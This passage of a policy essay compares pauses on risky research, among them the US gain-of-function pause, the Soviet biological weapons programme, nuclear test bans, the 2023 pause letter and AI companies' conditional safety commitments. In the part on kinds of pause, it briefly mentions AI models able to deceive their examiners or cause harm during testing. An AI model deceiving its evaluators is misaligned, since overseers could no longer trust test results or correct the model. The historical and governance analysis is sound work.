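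A dispute over the definition followed almost at once. NIAID staff listed projects that might qualify and then removed those they judged harmless, much as they had narrowed the list a decade earlier. This time the NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered a pause for the full list, according to an agency statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The order suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the projects were still on hold in September 2026.

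The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived in July 2026, long after the order's deadline. It prohibits federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society and has any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment or the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. It applies to every biological agent, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. Scientists must assess their own proposals and attest to the result in writing. An independent body reviews the doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists reported as posing no danger. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current grants and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years.

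The policy also uses federal funding to reach more private work. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must screen all its research in the field, including projects that others pay for, and report the dangerous ones every year, but it does not have to stop them. The policy strongly encourages institutions with no federal money to do the same, and warns that refusing may count against them if they ever apply for it. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by US entities would require a new statute. The Risky Research Review Act, one of the bills before Congress, would not do this, since it would set up a board to review proposals for federal funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

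Lipsitch told Huxiu's source that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to frighten people away from infectious disease research altogether. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, expects it to weaken the response to future outbreaks.

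The suspended projects cannot resume until agencies publish guidance and the review body exists. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 days in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline, which fell on 17 November. NIH does not appear to have met it.

### Applying the method to AI

Private companies do most frontier AI work with money from customers and investors. A government that copied the 2014 pause would stop university groups and publicly funded projects but not the largest training runs. Such a pause would also allow researchers to continue their work by moving to a company.

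The 2026 policy suggests a stronger version, in which a government could require an AI company that takes its contracts or subsidies to halt certain research across its whole business. The effect would depend on how much the company stood to lose. Five years without federal grants would cripple many biology departments, but an AI company that sells mainly to private customers could give up its government contracts and continue the research. The threat would also have the least effect on companies abroad.

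Funding gives a government information as well as leverage. The NIH could write to the scientists behind 18 projects within weeks because it already had descriptions of their experiments. AI companies do not have to submit their research plans to a public funder, so officials would need a separate reporting law to find out what research there was to pause. The select agent rules are a closer model for AI than the funding pause because they apply to anyone who holds the material. An equivalent AI rule would apply to anyone who operates a large number of advanced chips.

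The wording of the 2014 pause would also be hard to apply to AI. It required a forecast of what an experiment would produce, and in the Wuhan case people still dispute that forecast ten years later. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. A rule against training runs "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous capability would leave the first judgement to the company that wants to do the training. A limit on compute would not require such a forecast, but it would miss dangerous work that stays under the limit.

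## When restricted research continued in secret

There is no confirmed case of forbidden work continuing in secret during the pauses on recombinant DNA and virus research, but there are cases under other restrictions. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose genes he had secretly edited, three years after an international committee had called such editing irresponsible. The Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing a treaty against such weapons. Nuclear testing was less secret, but it is the clearest case on record of a restriction displacing work, since the nuclear powers moved their tests underground after agreeing to stop testing in the air.

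### Edited embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen sequence, made it practical in the 2010s. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on the subject in Washington. The organising committee's statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), encouraged laboratory research, including research on early embryos, as long as nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy. The committee considered clinical use irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The statement had no legal force and no end date, though the committee wanted the question revisited regularly.

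He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, began assembling a team about six months later. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. The team tried to disable CCR5, a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. In November 2018 reporters found documents about the trial in a Chinese registry. Days later, at the second summit, He Jiankui announced twins and a third edited embryo (Foong, 2025, *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He had kept the work from the public for a little over two years. Several American scientists had heard about the plan or the pregnancy but did not raise the alarm publicly.

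A Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and found that he had acted for fame and profit. His gene edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and doctors already had a simpler way to stop a father infecting his child. How much harm he did is hard to establish, because no independent examination of the children appears to have been published.

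The second summit's committee condemned the work but did not ask for a moratorium. It judged trials too risky for now and called for a responsible pathway towards them (National Academies, *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit*, 2018). In March 2019 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and colleagues from seven countries went further and called for a voluntary global moratorium until nations agreed on a framework. They suggested that five years "might be appropriate", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). MIT Technology Review observed that some of them had signed the 2015 statement, which had not stopped He Jiankui.

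Those five years would have run out in 2024. In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that this call has no legal force either and is meant to guide national legislatures. The three groups had repeated the call by November. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) cites news of companies trying to normalise the practice and rejects their claim that "the technology is ready".

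The companies work openly. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes a visit to Origin Genomics in New York, whose founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. In June 2026 other scientists reported editing human embryos at the one-cell stage, and *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes their colleagues' alarm. He Jiankui is out of prison and still does gene-editing research, without support from the Chinese government. Editing embryos in the laboratory is consistent with the 2015 statement as long as it stops short of pregnancy. It also gradually removes the technical obstacles, so the restriction on births depends more and more on people choosing to respect it.

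### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union objected at first but agreed to negotiate in 1971. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the American and Soviet negotiators removed the ban on research and the provision for on-site inspection from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, therefore prohibited the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but left each country to rely on the others' assurances that they were complying.

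The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs the decision largely from interviews with former weapons scientists, because the official papers remain secret. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades, and an ambitious chemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, saw the army as the only patron rich enough to help Soviet biology catch up. In a quotation that may be apocryphal, he said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The former scientists largely agreed that he was the most influential advocate of the expansion. He promoted gene splicing, so the Soviet state was organising a weapons programme around recombinant DNA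 at about the time Berg and his colleagues asked the world to pause parts of that research.

Soviet officers also thought they had reason to doubt that the Americans had stopped. Intelligence agencies exaggerated American capabilities, and security officers told scientists that the work had merely moved into universities and companies. When a Soviet delegation toured the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had also sent false reports of a continuing secret programme through a double agent. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes, after interviewing Soviet officials, that it did not affect the decision. Without inspections, a country that had disarmed had no good way to prove it.

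The programme that followed was very large. Davis (1999) estimates in *Nuclear blindness* that Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation with 52 sites, employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that military laboratories employed another 15,000. Some sites were only workshops, garages or cover operations, and civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. According to Leitenberg, by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with delivery systems, and it had at least seven reserve factories that could together produce thousands of tons within a year of an order.

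Secrecy on this scale depended on telling different people different things. CISSM (2013), a set of slides from a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes what each group was told. Local people heard that an institute did civilian research, and staff with a little more access heard that it worked on defences against biological attack. Only those with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, 30 people held that clearance. Many others must have guessed, and one senior scientist, Igor Domaradskij, thought only a child could have failed to guess. *Pravda* reported that the convention had come into force but left out its first two articles, which contain its central obligations. Zilinskas adds that the programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal.

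The best early clue came from an accident in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology institute, where an anthrax outbreak in April and May 1979 killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the Soviet news agency Tass blamed tainted meat and called the accusation "A Germ of Lying". Outsiders could not settle the cause until they could work in the city. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, plotted where the victims had lived and worked. Most were in a narrow zone running south from the military site, and animals had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers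 had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

American intelligence had quickly dismissed the meat story, but other officials were not inclined to investigate. Davis recalls that Western governments had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after 1972, and that in 1979 a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous".

The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and gave an insider's account of the programme. The British and American governments protested in private because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when their leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to stop. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. A British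 and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and their hosts lied to them about what they saw.

Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992, under American pressure, and decreed an end to the programme that April. The officials who had run it kept their jobs. Alibek defected that autumn, and Britain and the United States concluded that work was still going on. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let foreigners into its military laboratories, but its negotiators then stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. The three main military sites were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. A reliable account of the violation emerged seventeen years after the treaty was signed, and Russia's admission came after twenty. CISSM blames the delay on the treaty's lack of verification, and notes that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that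 would have added some.

The Soviet Union had run its biological weapons programme in secret since 1928, so the Biological Weapons Convention did not drive it underground. Davis suggests, however, that the pressure of arms control shaped the programme. Biopreparat's main purpose was to put a civilian front on work previously done only in military establishments. The more serious failure was that Britain and the United States disarmed while the Soviet Union expanded its programme, and critics of an AI moratorium fear the same outcome.

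It is less clear how much advantage this gave the Soviet Union. Nobody is known to have used the weapons in war, and the known deaths came from accidents. Zilinskas describes two besides the anthrax at Sverdlovsk. In the 1930s a plague researcher infected himself and two other people, and all three died. In the early 1970s smallpox escaped from an open-air test and killed several people. Davis wrote in 1999 that missiles carrying plague had been ready to launch before 1985. Leitenberg, who had access to later documents, found no evidence of such missiles and thinks the existing weapons could have reached Europe and China but not the continental United States apart from Alaska. The purpose of the weapons is also uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a 900-page history that could not establish whom they were for.

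Iraq had a smaller hidden programme, which by its own account began in 1974. It built a factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin, using some equipment from civilian vaccine plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers than any arms treaty provides, yet they believed that Iraq preserved its capability until 1995 while claiming to have ended the programme. In 1999 Davis reported that the inspectors had no confidence it had stopped. After the 2003 invasion, American-led teams searched the country and found no stockpiles. Inspectors who have been deceived may keep suspecting a country after its weapons are gone.

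### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958 and stopped testing the following month. The moratorium was informal, and the talks soon stalled over underground explosions, whose tremors can resemble those of small earthquakes. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspections in principle in 1957 but refused to say how many it would allow. According to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023), the Soviet Union feared that spies would discover how far it had exaggerated its nuclear strength.

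A table from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, lists 116 explosions in 1958 and none in 1959. France, which had not joined the moratorium, carried out all three of the explosions listed for 1960. On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and the next day it exploded a 150-kiloton device in the atmosphere. By the end of the year it had carried out 59 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever. The United States responded two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing with a 6-kiloton underground test, according to EBSCO, but did not begin a large series in the Pacific until 1962.

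The Soviet Union must have made at least some of the preparations for its 59 nuclear tests while the moratorium was in force, because no country can organise that many in a day. This was not a violation, since the three powers had promised only not to test, but it gave the Soviet Union a head start of several months. The world total reached 178 tests in 1962, still the highest for any year. The average from 1959 to 1962 was 63 a year, compared with 55 in 1957. The moratorium seems to have postponed tests rather than prevented them, although the crises over Berlin and Cuba would have pushed the numbers up anyway.

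Public alarm about fallout helped to bring the same three governments back to the table. Their treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed them underground, where the dispute over inspection remained unsolved. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* puts the number of countries that have since joined at 113, without France or China. The Stockholm figures give these totals:

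| | In the atmosphere or under water | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| US, Soviet Union and Britain, to the end of 1963 | 457 | 136 |
| US, Soviet Union and Britain, from 1964 | 0 | 1,199 |
| France and China, to the end of 1963 | 4 | 5 |
| France and China, from 1964 | 69 | 177 |

As far as anyone knows, the three signatories kept the ban on atmospheric tests completely, but they tested more often than before. They averaged about 31 explosions a year up to 1963 and about 41 from then until the last of them stopped in 1992. The National Security Archive judges the treaty a significant success for public health because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but says it helped them develop weapons by making underground tests routine. Moving tests underground largely met the aim of protecting people from fallout, but defeated any aim of slowing the arms race.

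The treaty also forbade underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, and some tests leaked, causing small breaches. In December 1970, an American test called Baneberry, conducted hundreds of feet underground, sent a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet into the air. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (National Security Archive, 2013) describes American officials noting Soviet "technical violations" while an informal understanding spared both sides public criticism. Britain and the United States similarly avoided public criticism when Pasechnik told them about Biopreparat. A government that detects a violation may decide that publicizing it would harm its own interests more than staying silent.

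The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban every nuclear explosion but has never entered into force. Its monitoring network can detect blasts equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, about one three-hundredth of the Soviet test of 1 September 1961, but whether a smaller explosion took place can be disputed. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The evidence includes a tiny tremor recorded that day by a station in Kazakhstan (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The head of the monitoring organisation replied that its network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found no sign of one, and points out that China would have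 had to muffle the blast, a technique called decoupling. Specialists still disagree about whether there was a test.

### What made the work easy or hard to hide

| | Edited embryos | Soviet biological weapons | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | A small team | About 65,000 at the peak | A national weapons programme |
| Physical traces | Almost none outside the clinic | Factories, a test island and a fatal leak, each with a possible innocent explanation | Fallout and shock waves that instruments abroad can record |
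| Motive | Fame and profit | Military advantage, distrust of the United States, money for science | Nuclear rivalry |
| Inspection | An ethics review, which the team forged | None until 1991 | None on site, but effective monitoring from a distance |
| Time until outsiders knew | Over two years | Seventeen years from signature | Almost none for a large test |

Whether research stays secret depends less on how many people know about it than on whether anyone who understands the work is willing and able to report it. The Soviet programme is strong evidence that a secret can survive even when thousands share it. Its staff lived in a police state, most of them had an official story to repeat, and few could have reached a foreign government. Pasechnik could expose the programme because he knew its purpose and got out of the country. He Jiankui's project involved far fewer people, but some of those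 who knew about it lived in open societies and could easily have reported it.

Physical traces were most useful for detecting secret work when they were hard to explain innocently. An atmospheric nuclear test is hard to pass off as civilian work, but a fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and a fertility clinic that edits embryos looks like any other. The nuclear powers could therefore maintain a ban on atmospheric tests without on-site inspections. A ban on biological weapons needed such inspections, but the negotiators had removed that provision.

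Motive seems to have determined how long people continued after they were caught. He Jiankui lost his position and was imprisoned. Chinese state media confirmed in December 2019 that a third edited child had been born that year, from a pregnancy that began before his exposure, but there appears to be no public record of a birth from a later pregnancy. The Soviet and then the Russian government continued for more than two years after Pasechnik's defection, despite repeated protests from the two allies. Exposure stopped a scientist whose own state was ready to punish him, but it did much less when the state was the violator.

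These cases cannot show how often secret research happens, because they include only projects that were discovered. If two projects are known, there may have been only two, or there may have been twenty, of which outsiders found one in ten. The undiscovered projects would probably differ from the known ones. He Jiankui wanted recognition and had already recorded videos announcing the births. A clinic that edited an embryo for a paying couple would have reason to keep quiet, and the child might never find out. Estimates of how long secrets last have the same problem, because a programme that is still hidden has no date of discovery.

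There is also a bias in the other direction, because histories of secret research consist of restrictions that somebody broke. This makes them poor evidence of how often restrictions fail. The American renunciation of 1969 was genuine, and Soviet intelligence never found a hidden American programme because there was none. But an agency convinced that its rival was cheating could take the lack of evidence as a sign that the programme was well hidden.

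## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then probably the most capable language model in the world, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

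The request covered only new training. Companies could keep selling the models they had, and the signatories wanted researchers to make those models safer and easier to interpret. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help governments set up new regulators, track large pools of compute, establish liability for harm and fund safety research.

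The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). By 31 March more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. That autumn the organisers wrote in The Hill that more than 30,000 people had signed, including more than 2,000 industry leaders and 3,000 experts. The total is now 31,810. These counts are the institute's own, and its checks were weak at first. The letter leaked before its planned release, some people added false names, and the institute vouched only for the signatories at the top of the list.

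### Where the mechanism was incomplete

The 2023 letter told laboratories much less about what to stop than the 1974 letter in which Berg and his colleagues listed the experiments they wanted deferred. Berg's field was also small enough for news to reach most of it by word of mouth. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the 2023 letter cites, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute replied that total training compute was a good proxy, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took, so rivals could only have guessed at the limit.

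The letter also did not name anyone to verify the pause. An inspector would have needed access to competing companies' data centres and training records, and no public body had a right to that access. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, acknowledged a wider lack of controls in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023): "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now".

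Each laboratory would therefore have had to trust the others. A company that paused alone would give its rivals six months to gain on it, but nobody would lose ground if everyone paused. The Future of Life Institute believed that the companies would privately welcome a pause and that a joint public commitment would relieve the competitive pressure. Even if the institute was right, a company would have wanted evidence that the others had stopped before it gave up its lead. It was also unclear when the pause would end, since the letter asked for "at least" six months and the institute accepted that the governance work would take longer.

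No leading laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, and six months later Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead". Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that executives could not stop because they were in a "race to the bottom". Goudarzi (2023) reported that in May the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask anyone to stop work. Companies also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, which Aguirre called "not nearly up to the task".

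It is harder to say whether any company went against the letter's request. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, reports a common view that companies would need more than six months to prepare before training their next big models. A company in that position could have complied without changing its plans.

### The objections and the replies

According to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI educator, called the proposal "a terrible idea". He argued that only governments could enforce a pause, and that governments would harm competition and set a bad precedent by halting technologies they did not understand. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that no US agency had clear authority to order a halt and that companies would challenge any such order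 in court, where they could claim a First Amendment right to train models on lawfully obtained data. Enforcement would depend on companies' own declarations, because data and compute were easy to obtain and had many permitted uses. Brookings thought violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower.

Tegmark disputed that last point in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said satellites can detect the largest computing clusters, and governments could start by making chip sellers identify their big customers. Tegmark is more convincing about training runs beyond GPT-4, which nobody could do on ordinary office equipment. But somebody would have had to build the monitoring system first, and the letter called for the pause to begin immediately. The institute had no real answer to the legal objection. Its own policy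 proposals included compulsory registration of large computing clusters and licences for powerful models, both of which would need new law.

Others thought the pause would merely change who was ahead. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, argued that it would hold back OpenAI while other companies, many of them employers of signatories, caught up. The investor Daniel Petre, quoted by Fortune, saw "no way" that China or Russia would stop. The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. But if it was too short for a rival to copy GPT-4, it was probably also too short to create a regulator. Tegmark said lobbyists exaggerated the problem of China, whose government had cracked down on its technology companies harder than America had on its own.

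The objection about present harms came from researchers whose work the letter cites. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the signatories of spreading fear about imaginary "digital minds" while companies exploited workers, took data without permission and concentrated power. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and holding them accountable for what their systems produced. The institute replied that it cared about these harms too and had supported measures including the European Union's AI Act. The two sides agreed on some measures, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But a halt to larger models would have left every existing system in use, so even full compliance would have done little about the harms Gebru and colleagues described.

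Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did not sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with governments willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted by Alexander). Some supporters of the letter agreed that six months would achieve little directly. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected the pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress and valued it almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent for later cooperation. That is a reasonable defence of a first step, but no pause took place, so the letter set no precedent for stopping.

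### Whether the time would have been useful

Ng also doubted that anyone could use the time well. He wrote in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023) that six months would make little difference on a "decades-long journey" to human-level AI. The acceleration of AI progress in 2026 has made that timetable much harder to defend.

Dario Amodei reaches a similar conclusion about 2023 for another reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies should slow down now, but that the idea "made little sense" then because the models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers now have plenty of real misbehaviour to examine in current models.

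Nora Belrose made a related argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She held that alignment theories devised before capable models existed had aged badly, and she expected alignment research to suffer again during a pause. Alexander offers some evidence against this. The alignment researchers he asked said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4, but he had asked only a handful and wanted a proper survey.

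People who wanted to stop earlier put more weight on other kinds of preparation. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that information security strong enough for dangerous models could take years to build, and that even decades might not be enough for alignment. He saw a risk of more than 10 per cent that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, and would have chosen an immediate worldwide pause if it had been up to him.

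Later events give this view some support. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately. The 2023 signatories had asked for several such tools, including outside audits and a way to track large pools of compute. Amodei's comparison with bacteria does not apply to these tools, because officials can learn to count chips without a capable model to study. Still, governments could have developed them without a pause, and in three years they did not finish. It is hard to be confident that a six-month pause would have changed that.

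Amodei, whose company would have been bound by a pause, still opposes one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as saying that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

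### Three kinds of pause

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Nearly all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant. Alexander sorted the proposals by when the pause would start and what would end it.

A *simple pause* starts now and lasts for a fixed time, as the letter asked. The organisers could find nobody to defend it, although many of the participants had signed. One reason was compute overhang, the computing capacity that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability afterwards. If the compute available for a training run grows by a factor *g* each year, then after a pause of *t* years the first new run can be larger by a factor of

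*g*^*t*

With *g* = 4, chosen only for illustration, a six-month pause allows a doubling and a two-year pause allows a sixteenfold jump. Alexander prefers gradual progress because it lets researchers find faults in simpler systems before they build much stronger ones. On these numbers, the objection to a six-month pause is modest, but it becomes serious for longer pauses.

A *surgical pause* starts just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most informative models to study, and ends before less careful developers catch up. Alexander reasons that if China were two years behind, the West could pause for slightly less than two years. A leading company could do this alone, but it would lose its lead. Nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is, so a cautious planner would have to start early and stop early. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 is about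 timing, and is compatible with a surgical pause later.

A *regulatory pause* lasts until a government has an agency able to judge new models. David Manheim, a participant in the debate, proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. It would approve small systems quickly but test frontier models for dangerous abilities, for example by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Alexander expects such a regulator to be overcautious, but he might accept that if the alternative were catastrophe. The regulator would offer much less protection against a system that could deceive its examiners or do harm during the test.

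The letter set a fixed time limit, as a simple pause would, but also asked for much of what a regulatory pause would involve, including new regulators and audits. It did not make the restart depend on them. Holly Elmore, who organised protests for a pause, told Alexander that campaigners like her mostly wanted a long one, in which either alignment or regulation could succeed. Manheim was surprised by how often opponents attacked something that supporters had not proposed. Belrose, for instance, warned that work would move into illegal laboratories, which is a greater concern under a long legal ban than under six months of voluntary restraint.

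### What changed in public debate

Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He mainly wanted people to be able to ask whether AI should slow down without being dismissed as scaremongers. Over the next six months, the US Senate held hearings, the White House called in AI executives, the European Union strengthened its draft AI law and Britain announced a summit on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute said its letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk".

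The timing fits that claim, but it also fits other explanations. The letter came out when ChatGPT was four months old and GPT-4 had just appeared, amid what Hurst (2023) describes as a flurry of public interest in generative AI. The European law was already in draft. Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans favoured some kind of pause, but without a comparable earlier poll, it cannot show that the letter changed anyone's mind.

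The letter at least forced opponents of a pause to argue against one. Ng complained that the letter got far more attention than it deserved and that "AI doomsayers" were winning the contest to frame the subject. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that its authors had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and no new laws.

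By September 2023 Aguirre saw the British summit as the best hope of "slowing down" AI. Two years later the institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition with no fixed term. The prohibition on building superintelligence would last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

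## Promises by single AI companies to stop under set conditions

In September 2023, as the six months requested in the open letter ran out, Anthropic promised to stop training larger models if their abilities outgrew its safety measures, whatever its rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original Responsible Scaling Policy, which obliged the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. A promise to stop or add safeguards if a stated danger sign appears is called a conditional commitment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar policies, according to Anthropic (2026). A company can make or withdraw a conditional commitment without a treaty, a funder or its competitors' consent.

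### From danger sign to halt

The company first names a dangerous ability that its models do not yet have. An example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is giving significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people who have only basic scientific training. The company also describes the safeguards that a model with this ability would need, such as filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model's weights (the parameters set in training). It then tests new models for the ability. If a model has it, the company continues work only if the safeguards are ready. If they are not, it stops training, withholds the model from release, or both.

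A model in training can become dangerous between two tests, so the company needs a safety margin. Under its early policy, Anthropic tested models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, which was meant to ensure that a model that passed a test would not become dangerous before its effective compute had grown sixfold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because it could not predict such margins with confidence. It also extended the maximum interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, and disclosed that it had finished one round three days late.

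The results were also harder to interpret than Anthropic had expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with human volunteers would provide better evidence, but they take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic chose to apply the safeguards whenever it was unsure, and it first activated its stricter set in May 2025. That rule is sensible while the safeguards are manageable, but it is much harder to follow when the only safeguard available is to stop.

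### What the companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. More companies had joined by February 2025.

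The Seoul promise covers training as well as release, and it has no exception for competition. However, each company sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests, judges the results and faces no penalty for breaking the promise. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report that three of the four big developers that had earlier agreed to let the British government test their models before release had yet to do so.

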